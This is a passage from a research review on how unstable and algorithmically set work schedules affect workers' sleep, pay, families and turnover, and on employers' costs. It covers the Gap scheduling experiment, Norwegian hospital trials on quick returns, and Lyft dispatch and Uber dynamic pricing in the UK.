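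Harknett and colleagues point out that having a child under five lowered sleep scores by about the same amount, 0.19 points, while working a regular night shift lowered them by only 0.10. The comparison with parents of small children is useful, but the one with night work is less so because the researchers compared night workers with everyone else in the sample, and 60 per cent of the sample had variable or rotating schedules. The effect of night work may look small partly because the comparison group was also sleeping badly.

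### Does the schedule cause the harm?

People with poor health, debts or few qualifications may have to take jobs with the worst schedules. Managers may also give the worst shifts to people they consider unreliable, some of whom are unreliable because they sleep badly. The Shift Project controls for pay and education but not for earlier health or the quality of the manager. Farkas found that workers who changed jobs mostly left their irregular hours behind, which makes it less likely that the workers' own disorganisation explains those hours. The finding doesn't rule out that employers with erratic schedules are bad in other ways. Surveys of current staff can also understate harm, because the workers who suffer most may have quit.

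Panel data, which follow the same people over time, can at least show whether the unstable schedule or the outcome came first. *Uncertain Time*, by Choper, Schneider and Harknett, used a panel of 1,725 hourly workers to do this for job turnover. But researchers have to compare each person with herself at different times to remove the effect of fixed differences between people.

In *Work Schedule Unpredictability*, Ananat and Gassman-Pines (2021) surveyed 92 low-wage hourly workers with children aged two to seven once a day for 30 days. They collected 2,221 days of usable answers, about four-fifths of the possible total. Unexpected schedule changes happened on 13.3 per cent of days, or roughly four times a month, and 87 per cent of the parents had at least one. Compared with their other days, parents were in a worse mood and rated their sleep as worse on days with a change.

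This design controls for anything that stays the same for a family over the month, such as a parent's temperament, a chronic illness or a bad boss. It doesn't control for things that vary from day to day, such as a snowstorm, which can both disrupt the shop's schedule and spoil the day at home. The comparison may also understate the harm, because a worker who never knows what is coming may sleep badly even before days when nothing changes.

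Williams and colleagues addressed both problems with an experiment in 28 Gap stores in Chicago and San Francisco. Managers in randomly chosen stores overrode the scheduling software to make people's days and start times more regular. They also offered a core group a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week, gave staff an app for swapping shifts, and received extra payroll hours for times when the store was short of people. Self-rated sleep quality improved by 6 to 8 per cent, or 0.2 points on a four-point scale, close to the difference in the Shift Project survey. Because the changes to schedules were modest, the effect is, if anything, larger than expected from the survey.

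But the estimate is uncertain. It plausibly ranges from about 0.04 to 0.36 points, and the researchers tested seven outcomes, so a strict correction for multiple tests would make the sleep result statistically insignificant. Only 48 per cent of eligible workers gave usable answers. Average effects on stress and work-family conflict were too small to distinguish from zero. Stress fell by 15 per cent among parents, but fewer than one in five workers were parents.

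The Gap trial also can't show how longer notice or an end to on-call work would affect workers, because Gap had already introduced both in all its stores, including the control group. Laws in Seattle and Emeryville, California, provide some evidence on notice. Schneider and Harknett report that workers slept better after each law took effect.

### Short rest between shifts

Clopenings were rare at Gap, so the best evidence on them comes from hospitals, where researchers call a break of less than 11 hours between shifts a "quick return." Evening shifts followed by morning shifts are common in nursing, and hospital payroll records show exactly when people worked.

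Short rest between shifts makes workers tired partly because it leaves little time for sleep. In one field study, mostly of nurses, quick returns typically ran from 21:42 to 06:54, a little over nine hours. If getting home and back takes an hour, eating and winding down another hour, and getting ready in the morning 45 minutes, less than six and a half hours remain for sleep, including the time it takes to fall asleep.

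Biology makes it difficult to get enough sleep between a late shift and an early one. Adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during waking hours, makes people sleepy, while the body clock determines when they can sleep easily. After a late shift, a worker may still be alert from the job, and it may be too early by her body clock for her to fall asleep easily. Trying to force sleep tends to make insomnia worse. The early alarm then wakes her before she has recovered, so she starts the next shift sleepy. Going to bed earlier on other days doesn't solve this, because the body clock adjusts slowly and a rotating schedule changes again before it has adjusted.

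That field study, *Quick returns, sleep, sleepiness and stress*, used objective sleep measurements and diaries to compare the same people's nights during quick returns and between two day shifts. They slept 1.02 hours less during quick returns, with a margin of error of about 12 minutes. They were also a little more anxious at bedtime and sleepier at work the next day. Their sleep was not noticeably more broken, which suggests that the main harm is the lost hour of sleep. Their ratings of stress at work didn't differ.

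Haukeland University Hospital in Norway then tested the effect of scheduling fewer quick returns. Researchers randomly assigned hospital units either to plan six months of shifts with as few quick returns as possible or to schedule as usual. Staff shortages and late changes kept the first group from eliminating quick returns, but it roughly halved them. Because the hospital plans its shifts a year at a time, the trial separates the effect of short rest from that of short notice much better than a survey of shop workers can.

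*Effects of a work schedule with abated quick returns* (Djupedal, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports small improvements in insomnia and daytime sleepiness, of 0.13 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of staff with excessive daytime sleepiness fell from 31 to 19 per cent in the units with fewer quick returns and stayed at about 32 per cent in the others. Work-related fatigue, measured by sensations such as lack of energy and physical discomfort, didn't change. Only 552 of the 1,314 people who answered the first questionnaire answered the second, though those who dropped out had similar initial scores.

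Sickness absence is a stronger test because it comes from hospital records, so it doesn't depend on staff answering a questionnaire. *Shift Schedule With Fewer Short Daily Rest Periods and Sickness Absence* (Djupedal, Harris and colleagues, 2025) compared five months of absence with the same months a year earlier for 811 staff who worked at least 80 per cent of full-time hours.

| | Fewer quick returns | Usual schedule |
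|---|---|---|
| Quick returns per person in six months, before | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Quick returns per person in six months, during the trial | 9.1 | 17.5 |
| Sick days per person in five months, before | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Sick days per person in five months, during the trial | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Absence rose in both groups, by a factor of 1.15 with fewer quick returns and 2.08 with the usual schedule. The ratio of the two gives the study's main result, a relative reduction of 44 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the difference between the groups before the trial. During the trial itself, the group with fewer quick returns took 17 per cent fewer sick days than the other group. Its absence had been unusually high the year before, and unusually high figures tend to fall back towards the average on their own. The result held when the researchers adjusted for earlier absence, so some benefit looks likely,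 but its size is uncertain. They also cite a quasi-experimental study in which absence rose less in hospital units that had to reduce quick returns under a national reform.

### Income and hardship

For hourly workers, unstable hours mean unstable pay. In the Shift Project's 2016–17 survey, the gap between a worker's longest and shortest weeks in a month averaged 32 per cent. Someone who worked 35 hours in the longest week would have worked about 24 in the shortest. At $12.80 an hour, the average wage in the next round of the survey, their weekly pay would drop from $448 to about $305.

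Even if her hours average out over the month, the rent may be due in the short week. If she borrows the missing $143 from a payday lender that charges $15 for every $100, she pays about $21 in fees because of her employer's scheduling. WorkRise, a US research network, summarises a study which found that food and retail workers with cancelled shifts and late schedule changes were more likely to take out payday loans, use a pawnshop or take on other high-cost debt. The debt could also come first, since someone who already owes money is less able to turn down a job with erratic hours.

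A second job would be the obvious protection against an unstable schedule. Of the Gap workers, 47 per cent had one, and about a quarter of those found it difficult to coordinate the two jobs. Before the experiment began, about half of the Gap workers reported some food insecurity in the previous month, and 12 per cent had been late with the rent or mortgage in the previous three months. Those figures have no comparison group, and low pay or too few hours could account for most of the hardship. The experiment found some sign of fewer financial difficulties, but only after the researchers allowed for household income. It found no clear change in food insecurity. Most staff didn't get more hours, so their pay became steadier but not much higher.

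### Children's care and behaviour

Unstable schedules can make child care hard to arrange, because nurseries usually want to know which days a child will attend. *Parenting Without Predictability* (2022), which used survey answers from 2,971 mothers in service jobs, found that on-call work, changed shifts, varying hours and short notice were all associated with more difficulty arranging child care and more conflict between work and family. Mothers with such schedules were also more likely to miss work. At Gap, almost a quarter of parents said their schedule had interfered with child care in the past month, and 56 per cent of fathers and 39 per cent of mothers had cancelled something important to their child in the past three months. The figure for fathers probably comes from only a few dozen men, so the difference may not mean much.

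Unstable schedules may also affect workers' children. Schneider and Harknett (2019) surveyed 4,275 service workers whose children were nearly eight years old on average. Parents with unpredictable schedules reported more behaviour problems in their children, both outward ones, such as aggression, and inward ones, such as sadness. *Parental Exposure to Work Schedule Instability and Child Sleep Quality* linked parents' unstable schedules to how long children slept, how much their sleep varied and how sleepy they were during the day. The Shift Project (2026) reports that children of parents with unstable schedules were significantly more likely to have wheezing episodes and to go to an emergency department with asthma.

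The researchers use mediation analysis to try to explain these links. They add a possible intermediate step, such as the parent's stress, to the statistical model and measure how much the link between the parent's schedule and the child's behaviour or sleep shrinks. Schneider and Harknett found that economic insecurity, less time together and the parent's wellbeing each accounted for part of the link with behaviour. In the study of children's sleep, such factors accounted for 35 to 50 per cent of the link.

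The method can't show whether the unstable schedules or the family's problems came first. A child with severe asthma can exhaust a parent, and a parent who keeps missing work may end up with worse shifts. An exhausted parent may also describe the same behaviour more harshly. There is good evidence that unstable schedules cause practical difficulties with child care, because the connection is direct and parents can observe it themselves. Lasting effects on children are plausible but much less certain. A daily survey or an experiment that measured the children independently would provide better evidence than another large questionnaire.

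### Control of one's own time

Workers can know their shifts two weeks ahead and still have no say in them. Almost 60 per cent of the Shift Project's 2018–19 respondents had no input into when they started and finished work. Those with a lot of control rated their sleep 0.26 points higher on a four-point scale than those with no input. On five-point scales, they scored 0.44 points lower for trouble falling asleep and 0.47 points lower for waking up tired, the two largest differences for any scheduling condition in the study. Very few people had that much control, and those who did may have been valued employees whom managers treated well in other ways.

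Some experimental evidence suggests that control over schedules matters. Harknett and colleagues cite a randomised trial among IT workers in which more flexible schedules reduced work-family conflict and lengthened sleep. The result may not apply to cashiers, because IT workers are usually better paid and can often choose when to do a task, while someone has to be at the till when the shop opens.

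Workers object to last-minute changes partly because they take them as a sign of how little their time is valued. Woods (2025), in *Temporal Autonomy*, found that service workers with unstable schedules were less likely to feel they were treated with dignity at work, and this held for each of five just-in-time scheduling practices. The link between unstable schedules and feeling less respected by a supervisor was stronger for women than for men, partly because of conflict between work and family. The effects of the schedule are especially hard to separate from those of the manager here, because a manager who thinks little of the staff may both speak to them rudely and cancel their shifts carelessly.

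Unstable schedules can also wear out the people a worker relies on. *The Double Bind of Precarious Work* (Woods, Harknett and Schneider, 2026) reports that workers with such schedules felt less supported by family and friends, and that the support they did have protected their wellbeing less. For example, a grandmother may be happy to look after a child every Tuesday but grow tired of last-minute requests.

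### Workers who like variable hours

Most workers say they want more stable schedules, including 80 per cent of the hourly fast-food workers the Shift Project surveyed in Los Angeles County. The survey question doesn't measure what they would give up for stability, such as extra shifts or the chance to swap a Saturday. Fugiel (2022) notes in *Compensation for Unstable and Unpredictable Work Schedules* that researchers have rarely looked at what workers might gain from unstable hours.

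Some workers clearly gain from variable schedules. More than half of the Gap workers were students, and only 28 per cent of them found it difficult to fit their classes around their shifts. A student may want ten hours in exam week and 35 in the holidays, which would look highly unstable in payroll data. The Shift Project avoids part of this problem by asking workers about changes their employer made, but it doesn't ask whether they minded.

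Norwegian nurses with fewer quick returns had about 43 per cent lower odds of reporting more sleep problems, but roughly twice the odds of finding their schedule unfavourable. They also complained more often that swapping shifts was harder and that continuity of care had suffered. In *Effects of Reducing the Number of Quick Returns*, Sunde, Djupedal and colleagues found no overall effect on job satisfaction. One likely reason is that quick returns compress the working week and leave more days off in a row, which some people value more than an extra hour of sleep. Djupedal and colleagues therefore recommend using quick returns more sparingly but advise against a complete ban.

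## Do stable schedules cost the employer money?

Employers have mostly assumed that stable schedules cost them money. A shop that can't send people home on slow days or call them in on busy ones will pay for some idle hours and lose some sales to queues. In the earlier example of a shop with a lunchtime peak, a four-hour minimum shift added $64 to the daily wage bill if the two full-day shifts stayed as they were. But that calculation was for staff who work equally well on any roster, always turn up and never quit. If a steadier roster makes real staff more productive, or less likely to miss shifts or quit, it could save more than it costs.

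The best test so far is the Gap experiment, which also produced some of the evidence on sleep.

### What changed in the Gap stores

The experiment grew out of a trial in three San Francisco Bay Area stores, where researchers and store managers developed seven scheduling practices between March and October 2015. Gap then adopted two of them in all its US stores, requiring managers to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts.

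The main experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores, 15 in the Bay Area and 13 in and around Chicago. All the stores had two of the practices, and 19 treatment stores added the other five while nine control stores didn't, so the experiment measures the added effect of those five. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, the 2018 report on the experiment by Williams, Lambert and colleagues, describes what managers did and how fully they carried out each practice.

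| Practice | What it involved | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Shift-swapping app | Staff traded shifts without a manager's involvement, and managers posted extra ones | 62% of part-timers with access posted or picked up a shift |
| Stable shift structure | Shifts started and ended at standard times across the week | At its peak, a person's shifts had nearly a 2 in 5 chance of sharing a start hour, against 1 in 3 in control stores |
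| Core scheduling | Each person worked the same days and times from week to week | Scheduled days became no more consistent on average |
| Part-time Plus | A core group got a soft guarantee of 20 or more hours a week | 77 employees across the treatment stores |
| Targeted additional staffing | Gap paid for one or two extra people in a regular four-hour window | 13 of the 19 stores |

Gap's scheduling software kept producing rosters the same way. It filled each store's labour budget with whoever was available, and managers couldn't copy one week's schedule into the next. Managers in the treatment stores overrode its drafts, in effect applying a different objective function by hand.

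The resulting schedules were only modestly steadier. A typical part-timer with 12 shifts a month worked about seven of them at the same time of day, compared with six in control stores. In weeks when the practices were in force, 41 per cent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes off the published time, compared with 46 per cent in other weeks.

### Sales rose and labour fell

*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the journal article on the financial results, reports that the five practices raised productivity, measured as sales per hour of labour, by 5.1 per cent. Sales rose by 3.3 per cent and hours of labour fell by 1.8 per cent. The participating stores averaged $125 in sales per hour of labour. At that rate, a store using 800 hours of labour a week would sell $100,000 worth of clothes. With the changes, it would sell $103,300 worth using about 786 hours, or roughly $131 an hour.

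These are "intent to treat" estimates, which compare all the stores assigned to the changes with all the control stores, whether or not managers carried the changes out. The managers who complied may also have been the best managers, so comparing only their stores with the rest could mistake the effect of good management for the effect of stable schedules. However, participants who don't take up a programme dilute its measured effect, as J-PAL's teaching guide on experiments, *Threats and Analysis*, explains. If stable schedules raised productivity by 10 per cent in the stores that adopted them, but only half the assigned stores did so, the estimate would be 5 per cent.

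Managers at Gap had agreed to make the changes only as far as business conditions allowed, and compliance was partial. Equitable Growth reports an estimated productivity gain of 16.4 per cent after the researchers adjusted for how closely stores followed the practices. That figure is a poor basis for a retailer's budget, because it describes stores that followed the practices much more closely than most of these did. Adjustments of this kind also normally assume that being in the treatment group affected productivity only through the practices, but treatment stores had launch meetings and monthly focus groups as well, which may have improved morale.

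The 2018 report gives a much larger increase in sales, a 7 per cent rise in the median. The difference is probably partly because a median is the middle value, whereas an intent-to-treat estimate is normally an average over all stores, including those where the changes failed. If sales in five stores changed by −8, −1, 7, 8 and 10.5 per cent, the median change would be 7 per cent and the average 3.3. The 2018 figure also refers to the intervention period, which began at different times in different stores. Revisions to the statistical model may explain some of the difference too. The 3.3 per cent figure is safer to use because it comes from the later analysis and counts every store assigned to the changes, including those that made few of them.

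Williams and colleagues estimated that the changes brought in $2.9 million of extra revenue over 35 weeks, against $31,200 spent on additional staff. If revenue rose by 3.3 per cent rather than 7, the increase was about $1.4 million. If Gap kept 30 cents of each extra dollar after paying for the clothes it sold, it gained roughly $410,000. That is still a good return, though the $31,200 leaves out the time managers and staff spent on training and meetings. Adopting the practices across the company might also require new scheduling software.

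### Where the gains came from

Staff sold to a larger share of the people who came in, and those people spent more, though the stores didn't attract more customers. Managers thought regular shifts helped employees learn the stock and the routine of particular days. Someone who works every Tuesday, for instance, knows which promotional signs to put up. Some managers also spent less time writing schedules. In one medium-sized store, the job went from three or four hours to an hour and a half.

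Equitable Growth attributes the labour savings to better punctuality rather than cuts in scheduled hours. With regular start times, people could catch the same bus every day. When one employee is late, a colleague may have to stay on or skip a break, and the store pays for the extra time.

If managers had fewer hours to give out, part of the company's saving may have come out of its employees' pay. In the data published in 2018, staff in treatment stores worked an average of 18.3 hours a week in the second quarter of 2016, compared with 19.9 in control stores, although about half of part-timers in both groups wanted more hours. Some people may have chosen to work less, since those who used the app worked about an hour less than scheduled in the weeks when they used it.

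### Would it work elsewhere?

There were only nine control stores, so a temporary problem at one, such as roadworks outside, would affect more than a tenth of the control group. The researchers compared changes in each group over time, which removes lasting differences between stores but not temporary shocks like this. The assignment wasn't completely random, because the three stores from the trial run stayed in the treatment group. Treatment stores received all five practices together, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. Total labour fell, so the higher sales didn't simply come from more staff hours, but extra staff at busy times could have raised sales without the other practices.

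A clothes shop is also a favourable place to test the idea, because a helpful assistant can persuade someone who is browsing to buy. Supermarket staff have fewer chances to do that, although they can still lose sales by leaving shelves empty. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that steadier schedules must hurt a retailer's results, but much weaker evidence that another chain's sales would rise by 3 per cent.

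### Do people quit over their schedules?

Advocates of stable scheduling often argue that it saves employers the cost of replacing people who quit. In an experiment at Gap, overall turnover didn't change. Preliminary results suggested that fewer experienced employees left, which may have helped sales. The experiment may have been too short to affect turnover more widely.

Much larger datasets suggest that schedules affect turnover, though not in the same way everywhere. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, analysed 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 US retail chains. On average, the chains kept 52 per cent of their employees over a year. Chains that gave two to three weeks' notice of schedules lost around 5 per cent of staff a month, while those that gave less than a week lost 7 to 8 per cent. At those rates, a chain would keep about 54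 per cent of its staff over a year with the longer notice and about 39 per cent with the shorter.

There were plenty of exceptions. One retailer with 12 days' notice lost less than 4 per cent of its staff a month, while another with similar notice lost nearly twice that share. Chains that approved most requests for schedule changes tended to keep staff longer, yet the chain with the lowest turnover approved only two-thirds of them.

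To find out which features of a schedule best predicted who would leave, Gallino and Apaolaza used LASSO regression on 166 measures of scheduling. This method penalises a statistical model for every measure it relies on, so that only the most useful predictors remain. They ran it separately for each company, state and type of worker, and got different answers:

- In grocery and convenience shops, fatigue and short rest between shifts mattered most. In fashion and cosmetics, fairness and consistency carried more weight.
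- Part-time and newer staff responded most to short rests, long runs of working days and unstable start times. Full-time and longer-serving staff responded more to whether their schedules were fair compared with their colleagues'.
- At two retailers, scheduling had almost no effect on turnover.

The method may produce some of this variety. When two measures usually occur together, as clopenings and short rests do, LASSO may keep one of them in one state and the other in another, even if workers in both states dislike the same thing. A good predictor also isn't necessarily a cause, since badly run shops may have both short rests and rude managers. Gallino and Apaolaza sensibly recommend that firms test a change in a few shops before extending it.

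### Evidence from nurses who visit patients at home

Bergman, David and Song (2021) tried to isolate the effect of the schedule itself in *I Quit*, a study of 1,182 full-time nurses at a large US home-health agency. The nurses typically learned each day's schedule the evening before. They were on salary, so an irregular schedule didn't make their pay irregular. The researchers measured volatility by dividing the standard deviation of a nurse's daily visits over 28 days by her daily average. A nurse who makes four visits every day has a volatility of zero, while one who alternates between two and six has about 0.5.

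Comparing nurses with steady and volatile schedules could mislead, because a manager may give fewer patients to a nurse who is about to leave. Her schedule would then be volatile because she was quitting. Bergman and colleagues therefore looked at schedule changes that happened when other nurses in the same branch took paid days off. Someone had to cover the absent nurse's visits, whether or not the person covering was thinking of quitting. The researchers estimated how much these absences affected volatility, and then whether the resulting volatility led nurses to quit.

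In the published version of *I Quit*, 30 days of high volatility raised a nurse's chance of quitting that year by 20 per cent. This relative increase would raise the working paper's baseline of 28 per cent a year to about 34 per cent.

The true effect could be smaller. In the working paper, the ordinary correlation between volatility and quitting was only 3 to 7 per cent as large as the estimate based on colleagues' days off. Covering for a colleague makes a nurse's work heavier as well as less regular, and she might quit over either. Dividing by her average number of visits doesn't fully separate the two.

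The researchers also simulated ways to smooth the schedules without hiring anyone or turning patients away. Spreading each nurse's visits evenly over her working week reduced volatility by 34 per cent and the daily chance of quitting by 16 per cent. Sharing each day's visits equally among the nurses on duty reduced volatility by 20 per cent and the daily chance of quitting by 11 per cent. The simulations assumed that schedulers knew every visit in advance, and some patients would have had to see a different nurse or wait for another day. But the results suggest that an optimiser could remove a good deal of volatility by rearranging existing work.

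### Evidence from shop and restaurant workers

The Shift Project followed hourly workers at large retail and food companies for about seven months in 2017, during which 30 per cent left their jobs. In their working paper, Choper and colleagues estimated that 41 per cent of workers who had recently had a shift cancelled would leave, compared with 27 per cent of similar workers who hadn't. They also estimated that 37 per cent of workers with three days' notice or less would leave, compared with 24 per cent of those with at least two weeks' notice. About a quarter of those who left gave a bad schedule as one of their reasons.

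Fewer than half of the original participants answered the second survey, but their schedules resembled those of the people who dropped out. As with the chains, employers with bad schedules may also have other faults. In the published version, Choper and colleagues find a strong link between instability and turnover for roughly the third of workers with relatively unstable schedules. A firm whose hours are only mildly irregular may therefore not reduce turnover much by making them stable.

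### Adding the hidden costs to the optimiser

A firm can make its optimiser count the costs of people quitting or working less well by adding two terms to the quantity it minimises:

R Σᵢ hᵢ(x) + E(x)

Here x is the roster, hᵢ(x) is how much the roster raises worker i's chance of quitting, and R is the cost of replacing a worker. E(x) is the profit lost through lateness, poor service and untidy shelves.

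In the earlier example, sending a worker home early gained the shop $54, or $39 after allowing for the risk that she would quit. If poorer work later in the week costs another $20, the shop still gains $19, so the improved optimiser still sends her home. It would keep her at work only if the hidden costs exceeded $54. With no loss from poorer work and a replacement cost of $3,000, her chance of quitting would have to rise by more than 1.8 percentage points.

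The calculation changes when workers are expensive to replace. Bergman and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing a home-health nurse costs about 20 per cent of annual pay, or roughly $15,000. At that price, a rise of just 0.4 percentage points would be enough. The business case for stability is therefore strongest for skilled staff and weakest for workers who are cheap to replace.

These terms count harm to a worker only when it changes what she does at work. If she sleeps badly and misses her daughter's birthday but stays in the job and serves customers just as well, the optimiser records no cost. It also doesn't record what happens to her after she quits. In the Shift Project's working paper, people who had left because of their schedules earned $154 a week less at follow-up than those who stayed, counting the unemployed as earning nothing. The published version attributes such losses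 to unemployment, and finds that people who had left moderately unstable jobs earned more once they found new work.

A turnover term could make things worse for some workers. If the software predicts each person's chance of quitting, the cheapest roster gives the worst shifts to the people least likely to leave, such as a single parent who can't risk a gap in pay. A firm may also count it as a benefit when certain people quit. Choper and colleagues describe employers who schedule someone for zero hours because they expect her to quit, which avoids a formal layoff. Using one average quitting risk for everybody would prevent this kind of targeting, but it would be somewhat less accurate.

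### Why profitable changes may not happen

If stable schedules save money, why haven't all competing retailers adopted them? Some may have good reason not to, because their demand has sharp peaks or their staff are easy to replace. Others probably underestimate the savings. Bergman told Knowledge at Wharton that companies estimate how changes in pay or benefits will affect turnover but don't do the same for volatile schedules. At Gap, managers usually had a budget of 8 to 12 hours to bring in a new employee, which all of them thought was too little. An analyst who estimated the replacement cost R from that budget would get a couple of hundred dollars, and the turnover term would hardly affect the roster.

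Forecasts can also hide understaffing. When a company sets this year's staffing from last year's sales, a shop that lost customers because it was short of staff appears to need few people. It then gets another small labour budget and loses customers again.

A better scheduling tool also can't remove instability that starts elsewhere in the company. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 per cent of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours at Gap, and managers blamed much of the rest on decisions at headquarters. Fixing that would have required the marketing and supply-chain departments to work differently, while the savings would have appeared in the stores' accounts. When the study ended, Gap shortened its notice period from two weeks to ten days. It later moved towards offering extra hours to existing staff before hiring new people.

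## What does algorithmic task assignment do to gig workers?

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms mostly pay by the job, whereas a shop has to pay everyone on its roster. When too many people log on to a platform, the workers therefore bear most of the cost, and a dispatch system can treat an idle hour as nearly free.

### How a job reaches a driver

*Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026), a paper by academics and Lyft staff, gives an unusually detailed account of the dispatch system at Lyft, Uber's main rival in the United States. The system runs a matching cycle every few seconds in each region. Each cycle starts with the riders who have no driver and the drivers who are logged in, have no passenger and have no offer waiting. The software scores each possible pair on factors such as the predicted pick-up time, the length of the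 trip, the pay and how busy the driver has been. It then chooses the set of offers with the highest total score.

The driver has a fixed time to respond, for example ten or twenty seconds, and can't receive another offer in the meantime. If she refuses or ignores the offer, the rider goes back into the pool and the software offers the ride to another driver in a later cycle. Food delivery is similar, but the software also has to allow for cooking time. *Gigs with Guarantees* (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system that collects orders for three minutes, groups those that one courier can carry together, and matches the groups to couriers.

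Refusals delay trips, so a platform may estimate how likely each driver is to accept. Suppose Ana is the best match for a trip, with a score of 10, but accepts only half her offers. Ben scores 8 and accepts 90% of his. The platform multiplies each score by the chance of acceptance, which gives 5 for Ana and 7.2 for Ben, so it offers the trip to Ben. Ana may suspect that the platform is punishing her for refusing earlier jobs, and in effect it is, even if nobody programmed a penalty.

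The software can instead assume that all drivers are equally likely to accept, an option Ekbatani and colleagues mention for fairness or simplicity. Ana would then get the offer.

Platforms can also deal with refusals by offering a trip to several drivers at once. If each of three drivers has a 60 per cent chance of accepting, a single offer fails 40 per cent of the time, but three simultaneous offers all fail only 6 per cent of the time. The platform can give the trip to the first driver who accepts, which is faster, or wait and choose the best match among those who accept. In simulations based on Lyft's records, simultaneous offers shortened riders' waits and produced more and better matches. The drawback for drivers is that they can accept a trip and not get it. In this example, two or more drivers accept 65 per cent of the time, leaving at least one without the trip. The simulations assumed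 that drivers would keep accepting as often as before, which seems optimistic if they often lose trips this way.

### Who pays for waiting?

Suppose riders in a city book 1,000 trips an hour. Each trip takes a driver 30 minutes, including the drive to the pick-up, and pays £12. The number of trips stays the same however many drivers log on.

| Drivers logged on | Minutes of paid work per hour | Pay per hour | After £4 of running costs |
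|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 48 | £19.20 | £15.20 |
| 800 | 37.5 | £15.00 | £11.00 |
| 1,000 | 30 | £12.00 | £8.00 |

The platform pays drivers a total of £12,000 an hour in every row. With 1,000 drivers instead of 625, the nearest free car is usually closer, so riders wait less and may book more often. The platform provides better service for the same money, while each driver's earnings after costs fall by almost half.

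This has a limit, because drivers leave when they can earn more elsewhere. But a driver deciding whether to log on thinks about her own expected earnings, not the trips she will take from other drivers. Too many drivers can therefore end up waiting, even if each has made a sensible decision. Refusing a badly paid trip is also riskier when many drivers are waiting, because the next offer may take a long time to arrive.

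### What Uber drivers' own records show

The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from drivers' own data. UK law lets people demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues used this right to audit Uber without its cooperation. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data on gig workers' behalf, and 258 drivers volunteered records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver with no common trip number, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by timestamp.

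They were mainly interested in dynamic pricing, which Uber introduced in London in February 2023 and extended to the rest of the UK by that summer. Until then, fares had depended on time and distance, and Uber had kept a fixed share, first 20 per cent and later 25. Under dynamic pricing, software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

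Hourly pay depends on what counts as work. Uber counts the time a driver spends on a trip or on the way to one. An employment tribunal, backed by the UK Supreme Court in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged on and available. After adjusting for inflation but before deducting fuel, insurance and other running costs, the researchers found:

| Average pay per hour | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
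|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Drivers were earning for about 60 per cent of their logged-on time before the change and 53 per cent after it (the second row divided by the first). Longer waits therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay, and lower pay while driving accounts for the rest. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting for an offer than carrying passengers.

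The averages partly reflect drivers joining and leaving, so the researchers also followed 114 people who drove throughout both years. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. After the change, 93 earned less and 21 earned more. Those who earned more accepted slightly more of their offers but didn't clearly differ from the rest in experience or hours.

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29 per cent. On some trips Uber took more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It also tended to take a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. If Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, the average of the two rates is 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £17 out of £50, or 34 per cent. Taking a larger share of expensive fares is how Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver,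 could rise by 38 per cent, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24, while its average share stayed the same. If those figures aren't adjusted for inflation, inflation explains part of the rise.

The evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The researchers conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful.

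But a model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data. If the old patterns had disappeared, those models should have failed too. The 2022 model's very poor score may therefore reflect the model itself as much as Uber's prices. A model trained on 2023 data also scored 0.89 on 2024 data, so pay had settled into a pattern that drivers could in principle learn, but they would have to learn it from their own trips, without the researchers' pooled data.

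Uber rejected the study. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company says it doesn't recognise the figures, that its average share has been stable for several years, and that drivers see what a trip could pay before they accept it. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) also reports Uber's statement that its UK drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier.

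The researchers also found a stable average share, though Uber calculates its share after subtracting passenger discounts and charges such as road tolls. The £1 billion doesn't settle the argument about hourly pay, because the total can rise when more people drive for longer. Uber has a better case that the study may not represent all its drivers. The sample is a tiny part of about 100,000 UK drivers, and people who ask a campaigning organisation to retrieve their data may already be unhappy with their pay. The study also can't show that dynamic pricing caused the longer waits. Drivers who met the researchers blamed a recruitment drive, which could have lengthened waits under the old prices too.

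### What is it worth to choose one's own hours?

Many people drive for Uber even though the pay is this uncertain. Uber's explanation is "total flexibility", and there is good evidence that drivers value it. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much they value it.

The method relies on the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which someone would work a particular hour. Suppose a driver expects to earn $20 an hour. On an ordinary Tuesday evening she would work for $12 an hour, so she drives. On an evening when her child is ill, she wouldn't work for less than $35, so she stays at home. If she had committed to both evenings, she would have gained $8 an hour on the first and lost $15 an hour on the second.

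In a 2017 working paper, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to about 197,000 US drivers between September 2015 and April 2016. They inferred reservation wages from when people drove and what they could expect to earn, then calculated what drivers would gain if they had less freedom but the same pay.

| Arrangement | Median hours per week | Median gain per week |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely every hour | 15.3 | $154 |
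| Choose the day's hours in advance | 7.1 | $49 |
| Work eight-hour taxi shifts | 3.1 | $19 |
| Keep to one weekly schedule for a month | 0 | $0 |

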